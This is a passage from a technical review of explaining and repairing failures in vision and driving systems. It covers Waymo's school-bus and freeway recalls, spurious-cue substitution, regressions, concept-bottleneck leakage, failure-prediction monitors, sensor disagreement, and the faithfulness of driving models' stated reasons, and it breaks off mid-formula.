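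The original circuit contains heads that copy a name to the output and others that suppress copying of the repeated name, which is Courtney in the example. Some of the restored heads pass information about the object, such as the bone, to these suppressing heads. This can weaken the suppression enough for the model to output the wrong name.

The researchers tested this account on the 137 errors that only the extended circuit reproduced. When they inserted the altered suppression signal into the original circuit, that circuit made the same mistake in 120 cases. They then replaced the information the added heads had taken from the object with information from a sentence about a snack, while leaving the input sentence unchanged. This restored the correct name in 107 cases. When they repeated the replacement but held the suppression signal fixed, 68 of those corrections disappeared, so much of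 the object's effect passed through that signal.

This is close to a full explanation of an error. It identifies the source of the misleading information, the heads it affects and how the wrong answer results, with an intervention for each step. However, it does not explain what property of a bone weakens the suppression. The replacement experiment also took place in the extended circuit, which only approximates the whole model.

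Zhang and colleagues did not test vision models, so their percentages cannot be transferred to detectors, but detectors could easily have the same gap. Vi-CD's class circuits come only from correctly classified photographs, and the faithfulness scores for the feature circuits are averaged over all 1,500 photographs. A circuit for "pedestrian" could score well on either measure and still detect a pedestrian that the real model missed, which would make it useless for explaining the miss.

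### Two tests for an explanation of a failure

The experiments suggest that an explanation of a failure should pass two tests, because each covers a weakness of the other. The mechanism it names should reproduce the failure when everything else is ablated, and altering that mechanism in the full model should remove the failure.

A circuit can be made to reproduce more of a model's errors without capturing more of the model's computation. On ARC-Challenge, Zhang and colleagues added a fixed bonus to the scores that a circuit for the language model Qwen gave to certain answers. Error reproduction rose from 38.5% to 62.8%, although the bonus did not correspond to any computation they had found in the model. They therefore call error reproduction necessary but not sufficient.

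Missed detections are even easier to reproduce, because a network with most of its connections ablated will probably miss every pedestrian. Reproducing a miss is therefore informative only if the circuit also detects the pedestrians that the full model detects. Comparing scores as well as decisions also helps. If the full model gave the missed pedestrian a score of 0.36, a circuit that gives her 0.35 is more convincing than one that gives her 0.02, even though both miss her at a threshold of 0.5.

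An intervention that removes an error does not necessarily explain it. Lowering the reporting threshold to 0.3 would recover the same pedestrian, as would raising all scores, but neither would explain why her score was so low. The investigator has to show that altering the named mechanism restores this detection, leaves correct outputs largely unchanged and works better than altering random parts of the same size. In the hypothetical detector that fails because of glare, patching the glare unit would pass this test, unlike patching the contrast unit.

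Of the vision studies, the work on written words comes closest to meeting both requirements. Each of its circuits was defined as preserving most of CLIP's response to the text, and suppressing the circuit removed most of the wrong labels with modest side effects, except when the text was along the border. The graffiti experiment provides good evidence for the second requirement but does not test whether the circuit reproduces particular misclassifications. The fading bicycle in DETR meets neither requirement, since nobody intervened on the stage where it disappeared.

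The errors caused by written words were also easier to study than most perception errors, because the researchers knew in advance what in the scene caused them and could make a second image that differed only in that respect. For a pedestrian missed at dusk, an investigator would first have to find what in the scene caused the miss. A pair of images that differ in the wrong respect can lead the search to the wrong circuit.

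## Why repairs aimed at a traced cause can fail

Tracing an error to a cause that is wrong or too narrow can mislead engineers when they repair a model, as well as when they search for a circuit. The repair fixes the cases that the investigation covered, but the error returns in others.

### What each kind of repair assumes

Engineers mainly repair perception errors by adding training data and retraining, changing a rule in a later stage, restricting where or when the system operates, or editing the network directly. Each repair depends on an assumption, checked or not, about the mechanism behind the error.

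Developers who retrain a model assume that the new examples will rule out the faulty computation and that training will replace it with a sound one. Suppose a detector misses low-contrast pedestrians, as the invented detector A did, and its developers add 5,000 photographs of pedestrians on lamplit streets at dusk to the training data. The network could lower its loss on these photographs by responding to the bright outline that a lamp gives a person, and it would still miss people on an unlit road.

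When developers add a rule to a later stage, they leave the perception model unchanged and assume that the rule will receive correct information. A rule to stop for school buses with flashing lights has no effect if the software doesn't detect the lights.

A restriction works only if the system enforcing it can recognise the forbidden condition. Waymo's first remedy for its flooded-road recall was a restriction. By 20 April 2026 it had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to a notice from the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026). CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026) reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets. The first limits may therefore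 have been too narrow. Waymo can enforce a statewide suspension using only a car's location, but to keep its cars off flooded streets it has to know which streets are flooded.

Editing the network works if the edited part causes the error and affects little else. Steering CLIP's circuits for written words met this condition less well for words along the border of the image, because it reduced accuracy on clean photographs more. The engineer also has to know whether another path through the network leads to the same error.

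### Waymo and stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a hinged sign on the driver's side. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the manufacturer completes and NHTSA publishes.

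Waymo's software had a rule for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that, a car stopping or stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

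The rule was older than the release, but Waymo wrote that the behaviour appeared only with the new prediction method. The failure therefore depended on both the rule and the method, much as the Tempe crash depended on both changing labels and a discarded tracking history. A test of the prediction stage alone might have missed the problem, because it arose from how a later stage used the predictions.

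The first known event occurred on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then continued. Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October while examining a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected cars so that keeping clear of priority vehicles no longer outranked staying still for a school bus with its signals active. The same release included other improvements to behaviour around school buses. Waymo knew of no collisions related to the fault and 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November. It decided on 2 December to issue a recall and filed the report on 10 December.

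Waymo left the form's "Description of the cause" field blank and gave the cause in the description of the defect instead. It also left the field blank in its later report on construction zones, so the omission may only reflect how the company fills in the form. The narrative is a fairly specific trace, because it names a release, a change to prediction and a rule about priorities. It does not explain what in the new prediction method made a car treat itself as blocking a bus that had stopped to let children on or off.

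Nothing in Waymo's account suggests that the cars failed to detect the buses. The repair made sense given that account, because the corrected rule would keep a car stopped even if the prediction was wrong again. But the rule could help only if the car had correctly identified a school bus with active signals.

### The violations after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to investigate whether Waymo's update was an adequate remedy and what caused the incidents that came after it. Most of the incidents the agency had identified in its earlier investigation took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo reported that every affected car had the update.

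Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Incidents could have become less frequent even if most of them came after the fix, because the period after it was much longer than the two months or so between the wide release of the faulty software and its replacement. For example, if there had been 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next seven months of school, 60% would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have fallen from 10 to about 4. The query does establish that the update did not end the violations.

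Neither Waymo nor NHTSA has published the causes of the later incidents. The corrected rule may have failed in situations that Waymo did not test, or the cars may have passed buses for reasons unrelated to that rule. NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), gives a partial account of one incident.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car without occupants was driving in Austin, Texas. A school bus travelling in the opposite direction had stopped for children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the worker answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus, four of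 them before the worker replied.

The November repair could have been working perfectly that morning. Staying still for a school bus with active signals takes priority only if the system classifies the vehicle as one, and after the worker's answer, the system no longer did. It is unclear from the account why the worker was wrong, or whether the car asked because its perception model was uncertain or because its software routinely requests confirmation. More training images of school buses might have prevented the question if the model was uncertain, but they would have made no difference if the question was routine. In that case, it would be better to investigate the worker's video feed or the wording of the prompt.

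The incident that first led NHTSA to investigate is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's description. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter sent a week before the recall, describes a Waymo that came out of a side street on the right of a stopped bus. It crossed in front of the bus, near children who were getting off, and turned left around it. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may not have had a clear view of it at first. If so, a rule that depends on seeing the arm would have been of limited use.

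The agency asked Waymo for the causal factors and "failure mechanism(s)" behind the behaviour, the role of remote workers, and the company's method of detecting and classifying stopped school buses. For each incident, it requested video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions for other road users. If these did not fully explain what the car did, Waymo was to add views of perception, planning or other elements that had influenced the decision. With such records, an investigator could find which stage failed in each incident and see whether the incidents before and after the fix had the same cause.

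### Construction zones on freeways

Waymo's recall of June 2026 involves perception, at least in part. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June, covers 3,871 vehicles that might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. Waymo said the cause was putting too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

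The words "and/or" join two faults that need different repairs. A car that recognises the cones but gives more weight to avoiding another hazard needs different priorities. Changing the priorities would not affect a car that fails to recognise the zone, because its planner would not be taking the zone into account. Detectors A and B posed the same problem at dusk, when one description of the failure covered two mechanisms.

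In April, six Waymo cars in Phoenix failed to recognise signs for closed ramps and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered a closed lane from an adjacent open lane by driving between the cones that marked the closure. If the April measures relied on lists of planned ramp closures, they might have prevented the first kind of incident but not the second. Waymo did not describe the measures in enough detail to tell.

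After the May incidents, Waymo again restricted freeway driving until it could find and fix the root causes. In the amended report that NHTSA received on 2 July, Waymo described a remedy aimed at both faults. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help. This was a sensible response to an uncertain diagnosis, because a lower speed reduces the danger whichever fault is responsible. But the car still slows down only if it detects that it may be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and all its driverless vehicles had the remedy by 29 June.

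On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were holding back traffic on a San Francisco freeway. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes these dates to a spokesperson for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The DMV said in a statement reported by CBS News that the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo's corrective actions.

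Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November and stopped driving on freeways throughout the United States. One recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and continue along it. Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). The other concerns hand signals from police officers and other emergency workers at intersections. Waymo had completed an update for that recall on 6 November. The recalls cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

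Waymo's June update failed to prevent the behaviour it was meant to prevent in the cars on Route 101, and the public accounts don't establish why. The cars may not have recognised the closure, or they may have recognised it but prioritised another hazard. The attempt to pass the police vehicles may have been a separate problem. The update improved the response to emergency vehicles for cars that detected a possible construction zone, so it may not have applied to police holding back traffic elsewhere.

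California's ban depends much less on the diagnosis. A car's map shows whether a road is a freeway, so the ban works even if the car's perception model cannot recognise cones. But the ban also keeps Waymo's driverless cars off freeways that have no construction, which is a serious drawback.

A cause found in the scene can be just as ambiguous when only perception is in question. In July 2026, Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox recalled its software because smoke might confuse its vehicles (Campbell, 2026, *Zoox Issues Software Recall Because Its Robotaxis May Be Confused By Smoke*). Smoke can cause at least two faults. A model may fail to report heavy smoke, so the planner treats the road as clear, or it may detect the smoke but miss the fire engine behind it. Training on images with the smoke outlined would help with the first fault but do little for the second. Fixing the second would require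 annotators to mark the vehicles inside the smoke.

### When suppressing one cue strengthens another

Recalls are poor evidence about mechanisms because several things change at once and companies publish little. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested under controlled conditions what happens when a repair removes one false cue and leaves another.

In the UrbanCars dataset, a network has to sort cars into urban and country types by body shape. Each image combines a car, a background and a second object. In the training set, 95% of urban cars appear against an urban background and 95% appear with an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars appear with country backgrounds and objects at the same rates. The network can therefore use the background, the object or the car itself to predict the type.

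The researchers measured how many percentage points of accuracy a model lost when the background was misleading, when the object was, and when both were. EIIL, one of the methods they tested, is meant to reduce reliance on false cues that nobody has labelled. It briefly trains a reference model, uses that model's predictions to divide the images into groups in which the cues behave differently, and then trains a final model to do well in every group.

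| Training method | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for one epoch | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, reference model trained for two epochs | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.9 |

With one epoch (one pass through the training data), EIIL nearly removed the loss from misleading backgrounds but more than doubled the loss from misleading objects. With two epochs, the effect reversed. An engineer who had traced the original errors to backgrounds and tested only for those would have concluded that the one-epoch repair worked very well. The method still helped somewhat, reducing the loss from two misleading cues by about 24 points with one epoch and about 20 with two.

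The last row shows the researchers' own method. It trains several versions of the network's final layer, each on images altered to disrupt one cue, and combines them according to the kind of change it detects in a new image. This avoids the substitution, but users have to know which cues to disrupt.

A small linear model shows how substitution can arise. Suppose a classifier distinguishes horses from dogs by three cues: a watermark of strength 3, a background of strength 2 and the animal's shape, of strength 1. In training, every cue is positive for horses and negative for dogs. Many sets of weights fit these data exactly. Gradient descent that starts from zero finds the smallest such set, which gives cue i, with strength kᵢ, a share of the score equal to

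cᵢ = kᵢ² / Σⱼ kⱼ².

The watermark's share is 9/14, the background's 4/14 and the shape's 1/14. After engineers crop the watermark out of every image and retrain, the background's share is 4/5 and the shape's 1/5. A positive score means "horse":

| Photograph of a horse | Original model | After removing the watermark |
|---|---|---|
| All cues as in training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Watermark typical of dogs | −0.29 | 1.00 |
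| Background typical of dogs | 0.43 | −0.60 |

The repair corrects the error that the engineers traced but creates a new one, because the watermark had outweighed a misleading background. Knowing what the watermark did inside the model would not have helped much. Setting its weight to zero without retraining gives the horse with a misleading background a score of −4/14 + 1/14 = −0.21, which is also wrong. The engineers need to know what the model will rely on once the watermark is gone. Training on photographs of horses in living rooms and dogs in paddocks would be a better repair, because the background would then be useless as a cue and only the shape would fit the labels.

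Real networks also face more than one false cue at a time. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard training set, have a watermark in Chinese characters. When they added a similar watermark to other photographs, nearly every modern vision model they tested became less accurate.

Later researchers have tried to deal with many cues at once. *MAVias* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024) uses one model to tag everything visible in the training images and a language model to separate the tags that define a class from those that don't. It then trains the classifier to avoid relying on what the non-defining tags describe. The researchers report that this outperforms earlier methods on several datasets, including UrbanCars. The method doesn't require anyone to name the cues in advance, but it would presumably miss a cue that has no tag, such as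 the fine detail that misled the inspection system studied by Kauffmann and colleagues.

### Updates that break what used to work

The horse on an unusual background is an example of a regression, a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) calls such cases in image classification negative flips. They are easy to overlook, because the change in accuracy is a difference between two quantities:

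change in accuracy = P(old wrong, new right) − P(old right, new wrong).

Suppose an old detector finds 9,000 of 10,000 pedestrians and its successor finds 9,200. Accuracy rises by 2 points whether the new detector finds 200 more and misses none that the old one found, or finds 700 more and misses 500. An engineer who reruns only the images that prompted the repair will count the gains but not the losses, because the old detector had failed on all of those images.

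Some regressions have no identifiable cause in the new data. Retraining with a different random seed changes individual outputs, so even a model with the same accuracy usually gets some cases wrong that the old one got right. Other regressions come from changes that look harmless. When Kauffmann and colleagues improved how their inspection system resized images, the system missed far more defects. In Waymo's August 2025 release, the driving system as a whole regressed because new predictions triggered an old rule in the wrong circumstances.

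Yan and colleagues reduce negative flips by adding a term to the training loss that rewards the new model for agreeing with the old one, with more weight on images the old model classified correctly. They found that flips became rarer still when the new model was trained to agree with an ensemble, a group of models whose outputs are combined. The approach suits a routine update better than a repair for a false cue. If the old model recognised horses by a watermark, it classified many horse photographs correctly for the wrong reason, and training a new model to agree with it on those photographs encourages the new model to keep using the watermark.

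### Retraining without an explanation

However, some repairs have worked in practice even though nobody knew what the network was computing. The best examples for automotive vision come from the group that developed HUDD and SAFE, the two methods that cluster failing images. Both were designed to improve the network as well as to describe its errors.

Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2021) describe HUDD's procedure in *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*. The software clusters the failures, then selects the images closest to those clusters from a pool of new, unlabelled ones. Engineers label only this selection, add it to the training data and retrain the network. The procedure raised accuracy more than existing ways of choosing images for retraining in tests on automotive networks. SAFE follows the same procedure but uses embeddings from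 an outside network. In *Black-box Safety Analysis and Retraining of DNNs based on Feature Extraction and Clustering*, Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues (2022) report that SAFE improved accuracy significantly and used less computing time and memory than the alternatives.

SAFE's success is the more informative of the two because the method doesn't need access to the failing network's internals. It also doesn't require anyone to name the cause before retraining, because the software selects images by their distance from a cluster. A wrong description of the cluster therefore can't harm the repair, so SAFE avoids the weakness that Johnson and colleagues found when they asked people to describe failures in words.

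Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) offer a reason why such simple repairs can succeed. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, they retrained only the final layer of networks that relied on false cues such as the background, using data in which the cue no longer predicted the class. This matched or beat more elaborate methods on standard tests. The networks had evidently learned to recognise the real object as well, but the final layer had given it too little weight. An engineer can fix errors of this kind with balanced data, without tracing the network's internal circuits, but must still know which cue to balance.

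These results show that repair does not always require an internal explanation. They are weaker evidence that a particular repair will last. Average accuracy can rise even if the network gets worse on many images, and the measured gain applies only to images like those in the test set. EIIL also looked successful on misleading backgrounds until Li, Evtimov and colleagues tested it on misleading objects. An engineer who retrains on clusters could similarly test the new network on groups of images that the old one handled well.

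### When a trace is enough, and how to test the repair

A trace is enough to base a repair on when the repair would work under every mechanism consistent with the trace. Removing a wrong label meets this condition because the label is wrong regardless of how it affected the network. A ban on freeway driving also meets it if the errors occur only on freeways. In practice, a trace is also enough when engineers can test the repaired system in nearly all the conditions where it will operate. Such testing may be possible for a camera that inspects one product on one production line, but it is not possible for a robotaxi.

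For the remaining cases, the test has to include conditions that separate the possible mechanisms. If developers have retrained a detector that failed at dusk, replaying the original failures only confirms that training took effect. A more useful test includes:

1. New dusk scenes that played no part in finding the cause or choosing the repair.
2. Scenes that break up the traced condition, such as a bright street with strong glare and a dark road without a lamp.
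3. Scenes that the old detector handled correctly, compared one by one with the new results.
4. Scenes in which some other familiar cue is misleading, such as a pedestrian indoors or on a freeway.

The second group would have distinguished detectors A and B, and the fourth would have revealed the substitution in UrbanCars. The tests should also cover the whole system, including any people it depends on. A simulation of the corrected priority rule could have predicted the remote worker's "No" in Austin only if it had included remote workers.

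Engineers then have to decide how many fresh cases are enough. If a system fails with probability p in each independent encounter, the probability of n encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of p ≈ 3/n, the highest failure rate reasonably compatible with seeing no failures. After 300 successful encounters with stopped school buses, the true failure rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 1,000 stopped buses a day would commit about ten violations daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 encounters without a failure, and they must be varied because repeated passes of the same bus stop are not independent.

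Waymo's statement that it has received no citations since March 2026 is hard to interpret without knowing how often its cars encountered stopped school buses. Schools close for much of the summer, and a car can pass a stopped bus without receiving a citation, as happened in the first known event of September 2025. NHTSA requested the number of encounters for each Waymo vehicle in its December 2025 letter.

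## Designing perception systems so that their failures can be inspected

Designers decide long before a failure which parts of a system's processing people will be able to read. NHTSA could ask Waymo for each car's predictions and planned paths because Waymo's software produces them, and the Tempe investigators could likewise follow Uber's labels from stage to stage. A readable output is most useful when later parts of the system depend on it, because an investigator can then correct it and see whether the error disappears.

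### Deciding from named properties

CB-SLICE requires concept bottleneck models, in which the decision layer receives only the encoder's probabilities for named concepts, so its output depends on those probabilities by design. This structure also makes a single error easier to inspect.

Suppose a car uses such a model to decide whether to stop for a school bus. The encoder estimates three concepts, and the decision layer calculates

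s = 4 · (school bus) + 3 · (lights flashing) + 3 · (stop arm out) − 6.

The car stops if s is above 0. One morning it drives past a bus whose lights are flashing and whose arm is out. The log shows that the encoder gave "school bus" 0.9, "lights flashing" 0.2 and "stop arm out" 0.3. An investigator can correct these values one at a time and run the decision layer again:

| Correction | Score s | Decision |
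|---|---|---|
| None | −0.9 | Drive on |
| "School bus" set to 1 | −0.5 | Drive on |
| "Lights flashing" set to 1 | 1.5 | Stop |
| "Stop arm out" set to 1 | 1.2 | Stop |

The car failed because the encoder missed both the lights and the arm, and recognising either would have prevented the failure. If the score had stayed below 0 with all three concepts correct, the fault would have been in the decision layer. This is an internal explanation of the second half of the computation, because the investigator changed concept values inside the network and these are the decision layer's only input. It doesn't explain why the encoder gave flashing lights a score of 0.2. Glare or low contrast could be responsible, but the encoder is as hard to interpret as any other network.

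### When a score carries more than its name

The correction test assumes that "lights flashing" measures only whether the lights are flashing. Developers often train the encoder and the decision layer together, by minimising

L = L_decision + λ Σⱼ L_conceptⱼ,

where λ sets how heavily the loss penalises wrong concepts. The encoder can then lower the total loss by hiding other useful information in the exact values of the concept scores. Researchers call this leakage.

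In the school-bus example, suppose that the drivers in the training recordings usually stopped when children were visible and often drove on when they were not. The encoder might learn to give flashing lights a score of 1.0 when children are nearby and 0.8 when they are not. Both scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so a test of the encoder would find no mistakes. But if the decision layer has learned to stop only when the score is above 0.9, the car will pass a bus with flashing lights whenever no children are visible. Raising the score from 0.8 to 1.0 makes the car stop because 1.0 is the score the encoder gives when children are nearby, but an investigator who tries this will probably conclude that the encoder was not confident enough about the lights.

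Engineers can test for leakage by trying to predict an unrelated property from the concept scores. If the decimals of the "lights flashing" score predict whether children are present better than whether the lights are flashing does, the score is leaking information about the children. Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the leak in this example. Engineers can also train the decision layer on the annotators' concept labels instead of the encoder's scores, so that it never learns to use the decimals.

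Both remedies can reduce accuracy, because the hidden information was often useful. A bottleneck without leakage can't distinguish cases that have the same concept values. If 100 scenes have the same values and the right decision is to stop in 70 of them, no decision layer can be right in more than 70. An ordinary network could use any other difference between the scenes. Adding concepts such as "children nearby" recovers some of the loss, but someone has to think of each concept and annotate it. If a model with a short list of concepts performs as well as an unrestricted network, it is therefore worth checking for leakage.

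### Monitors that predict missed objects

Developers can also leave the detector as it is and train a second model, a monitor, to predict when the detector is wrong. In response to a warning, the car could slow down and save the full sensor data and activations from that moment for investigators.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor for cases where YOLOv8, a widely used object detector, misses people. The monitor takes YOLOv8's internal features at three scales, suited to small, medium and large objects, and an embedding of the whole image from DINO, a general vision model trained without labels. It incorporates information from the DINO embedding into the detector's features, then compresses each representation to 64 numbers. The safety score is the cosine of the angle between the two compressed representations, so a small angle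 means the image is probably safe.

To train the monitor, the researchers ran YOLOv8 on photographs of people from COCO, a public dataset. They labelled a photograph unsafe if it contained at least one person YOLOv8 had missed, and safe otherwise. They kept YOLOv8 and DINO fixed and trained the monitor to produce small angles for safe photographs and large angles for unsafe ones. They set the threshold so that the monitor would mistakenly reject 5% of safe photographs.

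YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people in 2,693 test photographs. In the photographs that the monitor accepted, it found 84.5%, because the monitor had set aside many of those in which YOLOv8 missed people. Three methods that only look for unfamiliar images raised the figure to just 65.1–65.5%, because many of the missed people were in ordinary photographs.

The monitor was much less useful on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. Averaged over these six kinds of image, the share of people found rose only from 29.1% to 34.2%. For bad weather, the category most relevant to driving, it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. The paper's results table contradicts its conclusion, which gives a figure of about 85% for new kinds of image as well.

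Zimmermann and colleagues interpret a large angle as a mismatch between the detector's representation and the broader information encoded by DINO. But the monitor learned which angles to produce from training labels, so the angle is a learned warning score. A large angle does not by itself show that DINO detected a person whom YOLOv8 missed. When the researchers replaced the angle with an ordinary small network, the result on COCO was almost the same (83.7%).

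*LFA* (Keser and Knoll, 2026) describes a monitor that uses only a detector's own activations to predict whether the detector has missed any vehicle or person in the frame. The monitor, called Layer Feature Attention, averages the activations of each of four layers over the whole image, and a small transformer learns how much weight to give each layer. Keser and Knoll trained the detectors on driving images, then used the detectors' misses on separate images to train the monitor. They tested it with the detectors DETR and Faster R-CNN on two driving datasets, KITTI and the larger, more varied BDD100K. The table compares it with a monitor that uses only the last layer.

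| Dataset and detector | AUC, last layer | AUC, four layers | Error frames missed, last layer | Error frames missed, four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI, DETR | 0.89 | 0.91 | 6.0% | 21.0% |
| KITTI, Faster R-CNN | 0.79 | 0.84 | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| BDD100K, DETR | 0.77 | 0.80 | 33.3% | 13.2% |
| BDD100K, Faster R-CNN | 0.70 | 0.72 | 4.2% | 3.1% |

Using four layers always improved the AUC, which covers every possible threshold. But a car has to use a single threshold, and at the chosen one the four-layer monitor missed far more of DETR's errors on KITTI than the simpler monitor did. In the last row, the miss rate was low, but the F1 score of 0.81 implies that about 31% of the warnings were false. A few warnings that counted as false may have been right, since Keser and Knoll show two frames in which the detector had found real objects that the annotators had left out.

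The learned weights suggest which layers show signs of an error. With Faster R-CNN, the monitor gave half its weight to the second layer on KITTI and two thirds to the third layer on BDD100K. But the weights describe the monitor's computation rather than the detector's, so they don't show where an error began. A sign in the third layer may have begun earlier, or may simply reflect a dark or crowded scene in which detectors often fail. The particular weights are weak evidence even of where the useful signs appear, because giving all the layers equal weight reduced the AUC only from 0.84 to 0.82 on KITTI.

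Neither monitor can show why the detector failed. Both could give the same warning for the invented detectors A and B at dusk. Slowing down would be sensible in either case, but an engineer fixing the detector would still have to find out whether low contrast or glare caused the failure.

### When camera and lidar disagree

A car with several sensors can compare their results. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only detector and a lidar-only detector on the same recorded scenes. For each object that annotators had marked, they noted whether both detectors found it, only one did, or neither. The results for 187,544 objects in the nuScenes driving dataset show how much depends on distance and on the kind of object:

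| Objects | Both | Camera only | Lidar only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 37.8% | 8.6% | 22.4% | 31.2% |
| Pedestrians | 28.4% | 13.7% | 20.8% | 37.1% |
| Trucks | 46.5% | 2.9% | 24.2% | 26.4% |
| Traffic cones | 30.2% | 16.8% | 14.3% | 38.7% |
| Within 10 m | 70.9% | 10.4% | 13.5% | 5.2% |
| 10 to 30 m | 46.2% | 11.3% | 22.8% | 19.7% |
| Beyond 50 m | 19.1% | 3.8% | 18.8% | 58.3% |

Disagreement between the camera and the lidar is easier to interpret than a monitor's warning. If only the camera detects a traffic cone, the cone probably returned too few laser pulses, and an investigator can check this by counting the lidar points on it. Cao and colleagues found that cones and pedestrians with fewer than five points were often detected only by the camera. Camera-only detections were most common between 10 and 30 metres, where small objects return few pulses but still look sharp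 in the image.

Part of the disagreement comes from the detectors, not the sensors. Using an older camera detector lowered the share of pedestrians found only by the camera from 13.7% to 6.4%. This share was higher for pedestrians than for cars whichever camera detector the researchers used, so this ordering is more reliable than the percentages.

The last column of the table shows the signal's main weakness, which is that disagreement can't reveal objects both detectors miss. The detectors disagreed about 31.0% of objects and both missed another 31.2%. The camera detector missed 53.6% of objects and the lidar detector 39.8%, so if their failures were independent, both would have missed about 21%. Distance explains some of the excess, but even within 10 metres both missed 5.2% of objects, compared with the 2.9% expected from independent failures. Agreement that the road is empty is therefore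 weaker evidence than it would be if the detectors failed independently.

A car on the road has no annotations to check its detections against. If the camera detects a pedestrian and the lidar doesn't, either the lidar has missed someone or the camera has raised a false alarm. Cao and colleagues studied only missed objects, so their figures don't show which is more likely. They did use their findings to map each sensor's reliability by distance, direction and density of lidar points. Engineers can inspect this map before a car is on the road, and the car can calculate all three quantities while driving. Adding the map to four detectors that combine camera and lidar data improved their mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.3 points out of 100. A random map made one of them slightly worse.

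### Driving models that give reasons

The most readable output would be a sentence explaining what the car is about to do. A vision-language-action model takes camera images, generates text about the scene and produces a path for the car. *Alpamayo-R1* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a model that generates a short explanation, such as that the car is slowing down for a pedestrian, and then plans about the next six seconds of driving.

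NVIDIA trained the model on 700,000 video segments labelled with what it calls a chain of causation. When a person writes the label, they first watch the two seconds before a driver's decision and mark whatever might influence it. They then watch the next six seconds, identify the decision and explain it using only causes visible beforehand. This order prevents annotators from citing events the driver could not yet have seen. Models such as GPT-5 write most of the labels in a similar way, and people verify about a tenth of all labels.

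These labels explain why a human driver probably acted as they did. They don't come from the model's own computation, so training on them teaches the model to write what an observer would say about the scene. The path planner receives the network's internal state for the images, the car's recent motion and the written reason, so it can choose a path from the images and make little use of the written reason.

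NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to try to make a driving model's stated reasons match its actions. The model produces many outputs, and training favours those with high rewards. One reward compares the reason with a reference, another scores the planned path, and a third is 1 if the behaviour described in the reason matches the path in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that this training improved consistency between reasons and actions by 37%.

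Consistency is worth having, but a model can achieve it without using the reason. If it chooses to brake and separately writes "slow down for the pedestrian", it receives the full reward. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a reason as faithful only if changing it changes the action accordingly, with no other route from the image to the action. Every faithful model is therefore consistent, but not vice versa. This definition is probably too strict for driving, since a short sentence cannot specify every point on a path and the planner also needs information from the image. A more practical requirement is that changing the decision stated in the sentence should change the corresponding part of the path.

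### Changing the reason and changing the scene

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested this requirement on four models. They kept the images fixed, replaced the model's reason with an edited one and measured how far the path moved. Any change of wording might disturb the model a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

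Δ = D(path with edited reason, original path) − D(path with paraphrase, original path),

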